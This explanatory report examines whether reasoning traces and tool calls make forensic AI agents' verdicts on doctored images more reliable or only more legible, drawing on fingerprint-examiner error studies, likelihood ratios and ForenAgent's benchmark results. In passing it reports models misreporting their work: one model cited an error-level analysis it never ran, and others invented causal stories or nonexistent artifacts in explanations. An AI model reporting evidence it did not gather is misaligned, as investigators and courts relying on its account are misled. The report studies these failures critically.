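# Reasoning traces of forensic AI agents: do recorded steps and tool use make decisions more reliable, or only easier to read?

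## Forensic agents and the traces they leave

A forensic AI agent is an AI model that examines a piece of evidence, such as a photograph, a phone's storage or a server log, over several turns. It chooses analysis tools and reads their results before it gives a verdict. The verdict is a forensic decision, a judgement about evidence that an investigator or a court may use, for example whether someone altered an image or whether two samples share a source. Agents for image forensics are multimodal models, which are language models that also take images as input. A tool call is an agent's request to run one program (a noise filter, a crop) and get its result back. An agent's reasoning trace is the text it writes between and around its tool calls, up to the verdict.

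Suppose an agent calls a photograph forged and lists five steps leading to that verdict. The steps give the reader an account of how the model reached its conclusion. The reader can still ask whether that account describes what the model actually did, and whether the verdict is more likely to be right than one given without steps. Builders of forensic agents often answer yes to both. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* that the reasoning patterns of their system, ForenAgent, contribute to "stronger interpretability and forensic reliability".

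### The agent loop

An agent of this kind examines the material, picks a tool, reads the output, and then either picks another tool or concludes. The model writes each tool request in an agreed format. Ordinary software then runs the tool and adds its output, often a heat map the size of the original image, to the model's input for the next turn. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ATAR, an agent whose turns each contain some text and one action: crop a region, call a tool, or answer.

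The pattern goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which combined writing out reasoning with generating actions, two abilities that researchers had mostly studied separately. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, which is everything it has read and done so far, and picks its next action from a set *A*, such as the search queries it may send. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is all of language. An action from *L* is called a "thought". It changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It only extends the context to *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought), which the model reads when it produces its next step. A thought may therefore greatly affect what the model does next, or not affect it at all.

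Yao and colleagues made the same two claims for ReAct that builders of forensic agents make now, that it improves results and that its traces let people "understand the decision basis of model actions". Their results were mixed. With PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, ReAct answered 27.4% of the questions in HotpotQA, which require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. Acting without written thoughts scored 25.7%, and reasoning without actions scored 29.4%. On Fever, a fact-checking set, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone. Yao and colleagues also read 50 correct HotpotQA answers from ReAct and 50 from reasoning alone, and found invented reasoning or facts in 6% of the ReAct answers and 14% of the others. Those three and seven cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can give a right answer with a made-up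 justification even when it has a tool to consult.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) later disputed the source of ReAct's gains. In tasks such as the text game ALFWorld, it attributed them to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the problem at hand, and found no contribution from interleaving thoughts with actions. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms disturbed performance. The finding does not transfer directly to ForenAgent and ATAR, which learn tool use through training, but they too may do well for reasons that have little to do with alternating between reasoning and action.

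### One photograph, five steps

Consider an invented case with real tools. A photograph, saved as a JPEG file and said to come from a particular phone, shows a man in a dark jacket beside a delivery van at dusk. An investigator asks whether someone added the man. The agent's trace runs like this:

1. It looks at the whole image and writes that the man's outline seems sharper than the van behind him.
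2. It crops and enlarges the area around him and writes that the collar has a hard edge.
3. It runs a JPEG-ghost test and writes that the man has a different compression history from the yard.
4. It makes a sensor-noise map and writes that the phone's noise pattern is missing over the jacket.
5. It concludes that the image is a forgery and that someone pasted the man in.

The crop enlarges the pixels without measuring anything. It helps a model or a person see a badly cut edge, but a phone's sharpening can also produce a hard edge.

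A JPEG-ghost test looks for regions of an image that were previously saved at a different JPEG quality from the rest. JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each, more coarsely at lower quality settings. If a forger takes a figure from a file saved at quality 70, pastes it into another photograph and saves the result at quality 90, the figure keeps traces of the coarser rounding. The test saves the forged picture again at a range of qualities and subtracts each copy from it. At quality 70, the figure hardly changes because it has already been rounded that way, while its surroundings do change. The figure appears in the difference map as a dark patch, called the ghost.

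The test can miss forgeries. A pasted figure leaves no ghost if its source file was saved at the same quality as the final image or higher. If the pasted piece no longer lines up with its old block grid, the ghost appears only when the examiner tries the other 63 alignments. A coarse final save can erase the difference altogether. *Dual JPEG Compatibility* (2024) presents a related compression test with a similar weakness. After a forger resaves the altered picture, some altered blocks still look consistent, and the test works best when the second compression is weaker than the first. Smooth areas can also be mistaken for ghosts, because they change little at any quality and so look dark in every difference map. The examiner needs the whole series of maps to tell whether the dip occurs at one particular quality.

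The sensor-noise map relies on photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel of a sensor slightly too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The recorded value is therefore close to (1 + *K*) times the incoming light, where *K* is tiny, differs from pixel to pixel and stays the same from picture to picture. Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan turned this into a forgery test in *Detecting Digital Image Forgeries Using Sensor Pattern Noise* (2006). To obtain a camera's pattern, they take many of its pictures (more than 50, if possible), subtract a denoised copy from each and average what remains. Then they measure how well the noise in each region of the questioned picture correlates with that pattern. A region that lacks the pattern may have come from somewhere else.

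This method requires the camera, or other pictures from it, and a weak correlation can have causes other than tampering. The noise scales with the light, so it almost vanishes in dark areas. Overexposed areas carry none, and busy texture hides it. Lukáš and colleagues ran an automatic search over 81 untouched pictures. In 17 of them, the search selected regions of pure black or white, where the method does not work. It wrongly flagged two of the remaining 64.

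Phones have since made noise patterns harder to rely on. In *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025) point out that portrait mode's artificial background blur degrades the noise pattern in genuine photographs. They also found that several Galaxy models embed a shared diagonal pattern, which makes pictures from different phones appear to match. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested 30 recent phones and found that the usual fixed threshold no longer distinguishes phones of the same model. Attribution improved when they subtracted the average score against the other phones of that model, so a device-specific signal seems to survive.

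The man beside the van wears a dark, fairly smooth jacket. Its darkness alone could explain the missing noise pattern in step 4, and its smoothness could explain the dark patch in step 3 if the agent looked at a single difference map. Lukáš and colleagues recommend combining evidence from several methods, which is sound advice when the methods fail for different reasons. Here the jacket could explain both findings, so they would not independently confirm each other, even if the trace presented them that way.

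An "authentic" verdict would also have limits. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), guidance for human examiners from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, states that a skilled person can alter a single still image in ways a trained examiner may not detect. A thorough examination can show that manipulation is unlikely but cannot rule it out. A clean ghost test and noise map would not rule out staging either, because the man could have stood there at someone's request.

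### Scores, explanations and logs

A conventional detector would take the same photograph and return a number, perhaps 0.93 for "forged", or a mask over the suspect pixels. The result may well be accurate, but the investigator cannot tell from the number whether the detector responded to compression, the edge of the jacket or something irrelevant about the file.

Other systems add a written explanation to a decision that a separate module has already made. *INSIGHT* (Bagaria, 2025) describes a similar pipeline, in which some modules enlarge a small image, locate suspicious regions and match them to descriptions such as "unnatural texture repetition", and a language model then writes the explanation. Bagaria warns that models in this role often fabricate causal stories and report artifacts that do not exist, and so adds further models to check the text. Tan and colleagues object to the arrangement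 itself, because an explanation written after the decision can only describe what was already decided.

An agent's tool results enter the context before the verdict, so they can affect it. This is an advantage of the design, but it does not prove that the results do affect the verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on evaluating explanations of language models, warn against trusting any system's built-in interpretability without testing it.

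An agent can also leave an action log, a machine record of which tools ran and their inputs and outputs. Another examiner can run the same filter on the same file and compare the results. Examiners cannot check a written observation such as "the collar has a hard edge" this way, because running the model again produces new text that may differ, and neither version is a measurement. SWGDE asks human examiners for a repeatable procedure and notes made at the time, followed by an independent review by someone with comparable training. A log partly meets the first two criteria.

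A reader can use the log to spot an invented tool result immediately. Tan and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, wrote "ELA analysis reveals..." when it had no tool to run. (ELA, or error-level analysis, is another test for uneven compression.) An empty log shows that the model ran no such analysis. But the log can't show whether a result affected the verdict. It can establish only that the noise map existed before the agent answered, and the agent may have ignored it.

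### Legible, plausible, faithful, grounded, reliable

People often call a trace "transparent" or "trustworthy" without saying which of several properties they mean. The table separates these properties. The first four describe the trace, and the last describes the verdict.

| Term | Meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Legible | A person can follow it easily | Ask readers to retell the steps |
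| Plausible | It convinces a person, whether or not it is true of the model | Ask readers how convincing they find it |
| Faithful | It reports what in fact produced the verdict | Change the image, a reasoning step or a tool result, and see whether the verdict moves as the trace implies |
| Grounded | The features it describes are really in the evidence or the tool output | Compare each statement with the image and the log |
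| Reliable | The verdict is right at a known and acceptable error rate, and consistent on repetition | Run the agent repeatedly on material whose history is known |

The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations follows Jacovi and Goldberg, who credit earlier writers for it. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. They argue that if the explanation is convincing but false, this may be the worst case. They also hold that people cannot rate faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who already understood how the model reached its decision would not need one. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the computation behind it and so loses something. The practical question is then whether the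 explanation is faithful enough for a given task.

An agent's output can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose that someone did paste the man into the photograph, and that the agent says so but cites an error-level analysis it never ran. The verdict is right and the trace reads well, but the agent invented the evidence. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count this as a success.

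Now suppose the photograph is genuine. The agent writes that it answered "forged" because the noise pattern was missing over the jacket. This account is faithful, because the model would have answered "authentic" if the noise map had been normal. It is also grounded, because the pattern really is weak there. The verdict is still a false positive. An examiner who knows how dark cloth affects sensor noise could find the mistake quickly, which is the best argument for wanting faithful traces from agents that make mistakes.

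A remark can also be accurate without affecting the verdict. For example, an agent might correctly write that a man's shadow falls to the left, yet have given the same verdict without the shadow. Checking the remark against the picture shows that it is true, but not what drove the decision. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that removed single objects from pictures. The models' written reasoning sometimes left out an object whose removal had shifted the answer a great deal, and sometimes mentioned one whose removal had barely mattered.

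### Two claims and the evidence for each

The case for forensic agents thus contains two claims. The first is that working in steps with tools makes verdicts more reliable, and the second is that the record shows people why the agent decided as it did. Either claim could be true without the other. Tan and colleagues argue that the image encoders of multimodal models, built to recognise content, cannot perceive low-level traces such as misaligned compression blocks. If they are right, a noise map or a ghost test could improve verdicts even if nobody read the reasoning trace. A faithful reasoning trace could also help an investigator catch errors even if the agent were no more accurate than a plain detector.

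Judging whether an agent's decisions are reliable requires material whose history is known. The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same model with and without tools, or from removing one part of the system to see what it contributed (an ablation). The test must include authentic images, because false positives can't be counted without them.

Testing the claim about understanding requires other kinds of study. Audits can assess grounding by comparing an agent's statements with the image and the tool output. Interventions can assess faithfulness by changing a step or a tool result and checking whether the verdict changes too. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether a trace helps its readers, who may use it to reject a wrong verdict or may fall into overreliance, accepting the agent's advice when it is wrong.

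Success in such an experiment would still not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though no highlight reflected anything the model used.

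## How forensic reliability is measured, and how working in stages can change it

Long before forensic agents existed, forensic science relied on experts whose decisions nobody could check from their explanations alone. A fingerprint examiner compares two prints by eye and decides using training and judgement. The examiner can point to the ridges that mattered, but that does not show how often such decisions are wrong. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* reports that practitioners sometimes called the method "infallible" or said it had a "zero error rate" when an experienced examiner applied it properly. For about a century, no large study tested those claims.

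### Testing examiners on prints of known origin

Researchers now measure accuracy with black-box studies. They give examiners pairs of samples whose origin is known only to the researchers, then count the wrong conclusions. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, describes such a study as measuring the accuracy of examiners' conclusions "without considering how they reached those conclusions". The study does not examine training, equipment, procedure or notes.

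In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) reported the first large study of this kind for fingerprints. They gave each of 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. Each pair contained a latent print, left unintentionally, and an exemplar, collected by officials from a known person. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 pairs and from different fingers in 224. To make the different-finger pairs hard, the researchers searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that resembled the latent. Examiners first saw the latent alone and decided whether it had enough detail to be usable. They then saw the exemplar and chose between identification (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive.

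In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners made six false identifications, a false positive rate of 0.1%. Five examiners made these errors, and no two of them erred on the same pair. Wrong exclusions were far more common. Examiners excluded 7.5% of the pairs that did come from the same finger, and 85% of examiners made at least one such error. Yet 65% of participants said they were unaware of having made any wrong exclusions since their training.

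Error rates alone can make a cautious examiner look better than they are. Someone who calls every pair inconclusive never makes an error but is no use to an investigation. In the study by Ulery and colleagues, the share of different-finger pairs on which examiners reached a conclusion ranged from 7% to 96%. Knowing the source of a print doesn't settle whether it had enough detail to justify a conclusion, so the researchers could only compare each examiner's decisions to reach one with those of other examiners. A forensic agent's error rate likewise means little without the share of cases in which it gave a definite answer.

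Reliability also includes whether examiners repeat their own decisions. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners on 25 of their earlier pairs after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

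*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), argues that studies like these are indispensable because neither long experience nor articulate testimony can replace a measured error rate. When an examiner says that two prints match, the weight of that statement depends on how often examiners say the same about prints from different people. Casework can't be used to measure that rate because the true answer usually stays unknown, and an examiner may repeat a mistake for years without finding out. The 65% who knew of no wrong exclusions illustrate this, since most examiners made one within a single test.

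PCAST wanted evidence that a method is accurate, repeatable by the same examiner and reproducible by others. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* recounts that PCAST recommended black-box studies for methods that depend on judgement. *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016), an account of the meeting about the report, gives the fingerprint error rate as 1 in 600, or 1 in 300 once the confidence interval is included. The second figure allows for chance, which matters because the estimate is based on only six errors.

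PCAST's argument applies more strongly to a forensic agent. A language model can write a fluent, orderly explanation for a wrong verdict as easily as for a right one, so the quality of its prose is even weaker evidence that the verdict is right than a witness's manner is.

Black-box studies also have weaknesses. The participants in the 2011 study knew they were being tested, and most were volunteers. In a 2022 talk announced by CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry argued that such studies probably underestimate error rates because of poor designs and unsuitable analyses. Missing answers are one possible cause, since if participants skip the hardest pairs, the error rate calculated from the rest will be too low.

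An average can also hide large differences between people. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports on 173 examiners who made 8,640 comparisons. The estimated false positive rates were 0.656% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, but about four in five examiners made no errors on either type, and a small group made most of the errors. A court that hears from one examiner needs to know how reliable that examiner is. Similarly, one agent's error rate is weak evidence about the reliability of an agent with a different model or set of tools.

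### Examiners who agree but mark different features

Fingerprint examiners can leave something close to a reasoning trace by marking the minutiae they relied on, which are mostly points where a ridge ends or forks, and indicating which ones appear in both prints. *Interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2016) examined how far these records agree. In the study, 170 examiners each marked up 22 pairs of prints from a pool of 320, so about 12 people marked each latent print. Examiners also painted a map showing where the print was clear. The researchers counted nearby marks as the same feature, using a linking distance of 0.38 mm, which is less than the usual distance between ridges.

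When an examiner marked a feature in a clear area, typically 82% of the other examiners marked it too, compared with 46% in unclear areas. Of all the distinct locations, 4,269 (41%) were marked by only one examiner. Examiners' totals could be similar despite these differences, because two examiners could each mark a dozen features but have only some of them in common.

Records of exclusions were even less consistent. The researchers had told examiners to mark any discrepancy that supported an exclusion, but examiners did so for only 29% of exclusions. Two examiners marked the same discrepancy barely more often than chance would predict, and 11% of the features that one examiner marked as discrepant appeared as matches in another's record. Ulery and colleagues suggest that an examiner may see that the ridges flow differently without being able to locate the difference at a single point. If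 so, the exclusion could be sound even though its recorded basis is poor.

The study can't show which examiner recorded the features of a smudged print more accurately, because nobody has a correct list of them. The researchers could only compare examiners with one another. The conventional view among examiners was that the choice of features doesn't matter if they reach the same conclusion, but they often reach different ones, and then the choice is open to dispute.

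In *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) analysed data from several tests and traced some of the disagreement to the quality of the images. Examiners tended to agree about very good and very bad prints and to split over mediocre ones. Much of the remaining disagreement came from personal thresholds, or how much detail each examiner needed before reaching a conclusion. When examiners were divided over whether a latent print was good enough for an identification, the majority view predicted 81% of individual decisions, and adding each examiner's general tendency raised this to 86%. Examiners often failed to repeat their own decisions on prints near their thresholds.

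Such a threshold won't necessarily appear in the marks. Two people can mark the same eight features and reach different conclusions because one of them requires ten. Hicklin and colleagues add that some criteria may be impossible to put into words. Similarly, an agent's trace may list what the tools returned without showing how much evidence the model needed before it answered "forged".

Examiners can also agree and be wrong. In 2011 Ulery and colleagues wrote that a second examiner who didn't know the first conclusion would have caught all the false identifications in their study. Hicklin and colleagues withdrew the general form of that claim after finding four pairs of prints on which more than one examiner had made a false identification. The finding shows that some images mislead several competent people, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in casework, because they deliberately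 chose difficult pairs for the newest test, including some that had caused errors before.

### Describing the evidence before seeing the suspect's print

Examiners first analyse the latent print, then compare it with an exemplar, and then reach a conclusion. Some agencies require them to finish and document the first stage before they see any exemplar, and to record any later changes separately. This is meant to prevent circular reasoning, in which an examiner sees features in a suspect's print and then "finds" them in the latent.

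In 2004, FBI examiners wrongly matched a print connected with the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, recount the case from the Justice Department's review. The first examiner reinterpreted five of the seven points originally marked on the latent print so that they fitted Mayfield's print better. After finding about ten similar points, the examiners began to see others that were not there.

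The 2014 paper used the same 170 examiners as the later study of marked features. Its software showed the latent first and saved every change made after the exemplar appeared. Examiners added or deleted features at this second stage in 90.3% of identifications. A panel of examiners who reviewed a sample thought most changes were reasonable. For example, an examiner might be sure that three ridges became two in a blurred area but need the exemplar to locate the exact point. Occasionally, though, participants marked features that nobody could have detected in the latent alone.

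In the test's one false identification, the examiner first marked 17 features on the latent. After seeing the exemplar, the examiner deleted 16 of them, moved the last one, added 13 more, and rated the comparison "easy". None of the ten other examiners who saw the same pair identified it. A reader of the saved record could see that the examiner had marked the evidence for the match only after seeing the suspected match. But Ulery and colleagues warn that heavy revision is a poor way to detect errors, because examiners sometimes revised just as heavily before making correct identifications.

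Documentation also seems to have changed what examiners concluded. Examiners at first judged some latents good enough to exclude a person but not to identify one. On the 83 pairs that appeared in both the 2011 and the later test, they later identified 3% of these latents when they did not have to mark features and 24% when they did. Marking the features one by one may have helped them see more agreement than they first noticed, or may have biased them toward an identification.

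In the full data from the later test, all 103 identifications of this kind were correct, which supports the more favourable interpretation. But this group included only 179 comparisons of different fingers. If the true false positive rate had been 1%, examiners would still have had about a one-in-six chance of making no false positive errors. Overall error rates were similar in the two tests. Both tests showed the latent before the exemplar, so comparing them can't measure the effect of the order. The required marking was the most obvious difference between the tests, but different people took them, so other causes remain possible.

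There is only modest evidence that prescribed stages make human examiners more accurate. Keeping an early description fixed makes later changes visible, and requiring detailed notes may lead examiners to reach definite conclusions more often, but neither result shows that the procedure reduces false identifications. An agent's builders could make later changes visible in the same way by having the model describe a photograph before it receives any tool results and preserving that first description in the log.

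### What another stage can add

A further step can improve a decision by bringing in information the agent did not have. The sensor-noise test on the photograph of the man beside the van does this by using other pictures from the same phone. A JPEG-ghost test computes its map from the questioned file alone, so it adds no information that the file did not already contain. It can still help greatly, because it turns a pattern that the model can't detect into one that it can.

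A step can also lead an agent to drop a hypothesis. If one ghost map suggests that someone pasted in the man, but the full series shows his jacket dark at every quality setting, the agent should consider pasting less likely. A test is useful in this way only if some possible results would count against the agent's current view, and if the agent would revise its view in response to them.

In the 2014 paper, new information moved human fingerprint examiners' judgements in the right direction. The examiners reconsidered latents that they had first thought good enough only for exclusion. They upgraded 27.2% of these latents to good enough for identification when the exemplar came from the same finger, and 2.1% when it came from a different finger. They did not know which pairs came from the same finger, so the exemplar itself must have caused most of the difference.

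Separate steps also make mistakes easier to find, such as an agent misreading a noise map over dark cloth. This helps only if somebody checks the steps before acting on the verdict.

### Five good steps and a bad verdict

Longer procedures create more opportunities for error. Suppose an agent takes five steps and gets each one right 95% of the time. Suppose also that the errors are independent and that any one of them ruins the verdict. The chance of getting through all five is

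0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

The agent therefore gives a sound verdict about 77% of the time, even though each step looks dependable on its own. With ten such steps, the figure falls to 60%. To reach 95% over five steps, the agent would have to get each step right about 99% of the time.

The 77% figure assumes that the five steps fail independently and that the agent repairs none of its errors. If the steps tend to fail on the same difficult images, the errors overlap and fewer verdicts are wrong. The agent would be right 95% of the time if the steps always failed together, and 75% of the time if they never did. An agent that noticed and repaired half of its errors at each step would raise the figure from 77% to about 88%.

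Many errors are also harmless. The agent looking at the van may misjudge the edge of the man's collar and still reach the right verdict from the noise map. The calculation applies to steps that depend on each other, such as choosing the wrong region and then running every later test on it, but not to several tests that each address the whole question. If three independent tests were each right 95% of the time and the agent followed the majority, it would be right more than 99% of the time.

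That last figure explains the appeal of using many tools. It also depends heavily on the word "independent".

### When two tools detect the same thing

Forensic scientists often express the strength of a finding as a likelihood ratio. For a tool that checks photographs, it is

likelihood ratio = P(result if the image is forged) ÷ P(result if the image is authentic).

A tool that flags 50% of forged images and 10% of authentic ones has a likelihood ratio of 5 when it raises a flag. A ratio of 1 means the result is equally likely for forged and authentic images, so it has no value as evidence. A ratio below 1 favours authenticity. In fingerprint work, the two propositions are that the prints share a source and that they don't. Busey and Coon (2023) use likelihood ratios in *Not all identification conclusions are equal* to measure how strongly examiners' conclusions support one proposition over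 the other.

To turn a likelihood ratio into a probability, one also needs the prior, which is the probability of forgery before anyone saw the test result. Bayes' rule connects them:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

Even when a test is very good, the chance that an identification is correct depends on the prior, which here is the share of comparisons that involve the same finger. The figures that Ulery and colleagues published in 2011 imply a likelihood ratio of roughly 400 for an examiner's identification. In their test, 59% of the relevant comparisons involved the same finger, and 99.8% of identifications were correct. If only one comparison in a thousand had involved the same finger, examiners with the same error rates would have been right in about 30% of their identifications.

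If 100 of 1,000 photographs are forged, the prior probability of forgery is 10%. An agent has two tools, each with the rates given above. The first flags 50 of the forged photographs and 90 of the authentic ones, so 50 of the 140 flagged photographs, or about 36%, are forged. How much a flag from the second tool changes that probability depends on how the tools are related.

| Photographs with these results | Forged | Authentic | Probability of forgery |
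|---|---|---|---|
| First tool flags | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Both flag, tools independent | 25 | 9 | 74% |
| Both flag, tools partly overlap | 40 | 36 | 53% |
| Both flag, tools detect the same thing | 50 | 90 | 36% |

The tools are independent if a flag from the first does not make a flag from the second more likely, either among forged images or among authentic ones. In that case, the second tool flags half of the 50 remaining forgeries and a tenth of the 90 remaining authentic photographs. The likelihood ratios multiply to 25, and the probability that an image flagged by both tools is forged rises to 74%.

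If both tools respond to the same property, the second flags the same photographs again, so the probability stays at 36%. Real tools will often fall between these cases, as in the table's third row. Combining the results correctly means multiplying the first tool's likelihood ratio by the second's *given the first result*, which may be much less than 5.

The noise map and the ghost test on the man beside the van may overlap in this way, since his jacket could explain both results. An agent that treats them as independent counts the jacket twice. With five tools, flags with a likelihood ratio of 5 each would raise a 10% prior to 99.7% if they were independent, but only to 36% if they all had the same cause. The agent could write the same trace in both cases.

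Human examiners' errors overlap in this way too. In the 2011 study, examiners wrongly excluded 5.3% of all the same-finger pairs they saw, including those where they found the latent unusable. If all pairs had been equally likely to mislead examiners, two examiners would both have wrongly excluded the same pair about 0.3% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85%, nearly three times as high. It was higher because distorted prints tended to mislead more than one examiner. A second opinion still caught most of the errors, but fewer than it would have if the examiners' errors had been independent.

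An agent's claim in a trace that several tools "converge" on forgery can therefore overstate the evidence, even if every tool ran correctly and the agent reported each result accurately. The individual results don't reveal the overlap. To measure it, researchers would have to run the tools on many images of known history, including genuine photographs of dark clothing, and count how often the tools raise false alarms together. They would need the same kind of data to establish the likelihood ratio of even one tool.

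The agent may also have no good basis for choosing the prior. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that forensic examiners should not judge the strength of the rest of a case, partly because police and prosecutors may give them an incomplete or slanted account of it. That reasoning favours an agent that reports how strongly the image evidence points towards forgery and leaves the prior to people who know the other evidence, rather than one that combines the two in a single "forged" verdict.

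Finally, agents choose which tools to run and which results to mention. Suppose an agent runs ten independent tools, each of which wrongly flags 10% of authentic images. An authentic image then has a 65% chance of being flagged by at least one tool and a 26% chance of being flagged by two or more. A trace that describes only the flags would make these chance errors look like evidence of manipulation.

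A result that finds nothing is also evidence. With the rates used here, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. If only one of three independent tools flags a photograph, the probability of forgery is about 15%. A reader told only about the flag would estimate 36%, and would need the action log to find the other two results.

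## Accuracy of image-forensics agents with and without tools

Builders of image-forensics agents usually report one accuracy figure for the finished system. That figure combines the effects of the model's training images, the information its tools supply and the text it writes as it works. Separating these effects requires comparisons within each study. This section starts with ForenAgent, which Zhang and colleagues presented in December 2025.

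### How ForenAgent learns its procedure

Zhang and colleagues built an image collection, FABench, because older collections relied on outdated image generators. It holds 40,000 authentic photographs from COCO (a standard set of everyday scenes), 30,000 fully synthetic images, and 30,000 tampered images in which a generator replaced part of a real photograph. The test uses 700 images of each kind, and the model must identify each image as authentic, synthetic or tampered.

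ForenAgent is built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open multimodal model. It can write Python code to crop or enhance an image, and it can call 12 forensic filters. Four examine frequencies, three examine noise and two examine edges. The other three look for JPEG ghosts, smoothing left by a median filter, and unusual correlations between neighbouring pixels.

In the first of two training stages, ForenAgent learned to imitate traces that GPT-4.1 produced while examining FABench images with tools. Zhang and colleagues kept a trace only if the final label was right and the code and tool calls had the correct format. For tampered images, the answer also had to name the altered object. This filter left about 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, but it did not check whether the reasoning steps were sound. A random guess among the three labels would be right a third of the time, so a trace that misread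 a noise map could still end with the right label and enter the training set.

The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model made eight attempts at each image, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. The score rewarded a correct label, a valid format and good tool use. One part of the tool reward pays the agent for running a forensic filter before any crop or enhancement:

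R = γ^(t − 1) if a forensic filter comes first, and 0 otherwise.

Here *t* is the turn on which the agent first runs a filter, and γ lies between 0 and 1, so the agent gets a larger reward for running a filter earlier. Other parts of the reward are for valid and coherent tool calls, cropping, and running a filter on a crop immediately after making it.

ForenAgent moves from the whole image to a suspicious region partly because its training rewarded that routine, though Zhang and colleagues describe its reasoning patterns as emergent and compare them to human thinking. The routine makes the traces look methodical, and it does seem to improve accuracy. Accuracy fell from 89.5% to 86.4% without the reward for starting with a filter, and to 88.0% without the reward for filtering a new crop. The smaller drop is about 30 test images, at 21 images per percentage point.

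### Tools made general models more suspicious

Zhang and colleagues also gave the toolbox to general-purpose models that had no forensic training. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 64.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 44.7% to 54.4%.

Both models called far more authentic photographs fake with tools than without them, which these averages don't show. Of 700 authentic photographs, GPT-4.1 correctly identified 95.9% without tools and 70.4% with them, while Gemini's share fell from 96.9% to 57.1%.

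Without tools, both models labelled most images authentic, including most of the fakes. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled only 13.0% of the tampered images, and tools raised this to 65.7%. Since two-thirds of the test images are fake, a model can gain accuracy simply by labelling more images as fake.

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate suspicion from skill. Its sensitivity measure is

d′ = z(share of fakes called fake) − z(share of genuine images called fake),

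where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard normal curve. A model that can't tell the two groups apart has a d′ of 0, however often it answers "fake". The last three columns below follow from the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues published. They count an image as "called fake" whether the model labelled it synthetic or tampered.

| Model | Three-way accuracy | Genuine images called fake | Fakes called fake | d′ |
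|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.4% | 4% | 32% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 with tools | 64.7% | 30% | 82% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.7% | 3% | 22% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 54.4% | 43% | 78% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.0% | 9% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B with tools | 57.4% | 40% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained, no tools | 79.7% | 22% | 90% | 2.1 |
| UnivFD, trained detector | 81.1% | 4% | 95% | 3.4 |
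| ForenAgent | 89.5% | 5% | 93% | 3.2 |

Measured by d′, tools hardly changed how well the three untrained models distinguished fake images from genuine ones. They mainly changed how readily the models answered "fake". Small differences in d′ mean little, because the calculation assumes that the strength of a model's evidence that an image is fake is normally distributed, with the same spread for fake and genuine images. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the models' ability to tell the two apart improved as much as their accuracy did.

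Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs are fake. At these rates, GPT-4.1 without tools would flag about 69 photographs, of which 32 (46%) would be fake. With tools, it would flag about 348, of which 82 (23%) would be fake. That could be a good trade for a first screening if someone checks every flagged photograph, but it would be a bad one for a verdict that people act on directly.

One likely cause is that forensic maps nearly always contain some bright area, and an untrained model may mistake ordinary texture for tampering. In *ForgeryVCR*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) left out of their own agent a tool that compared each image with a generative model's reconstruction of it, because the tool highlighted the hair and faces of real people as strongly as it highlighted forgeries. Another possible cause is the prompt, because a model given tools is also told to use them to look for manipulation.

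### What ForenAgent's lead consists of

The small Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 79.7% accuracy after training on FABench images without tools. This training improved accuracy far more than giving GPT-4.1 tools without training it, even though GPT-4.1 is a much stronger general model.

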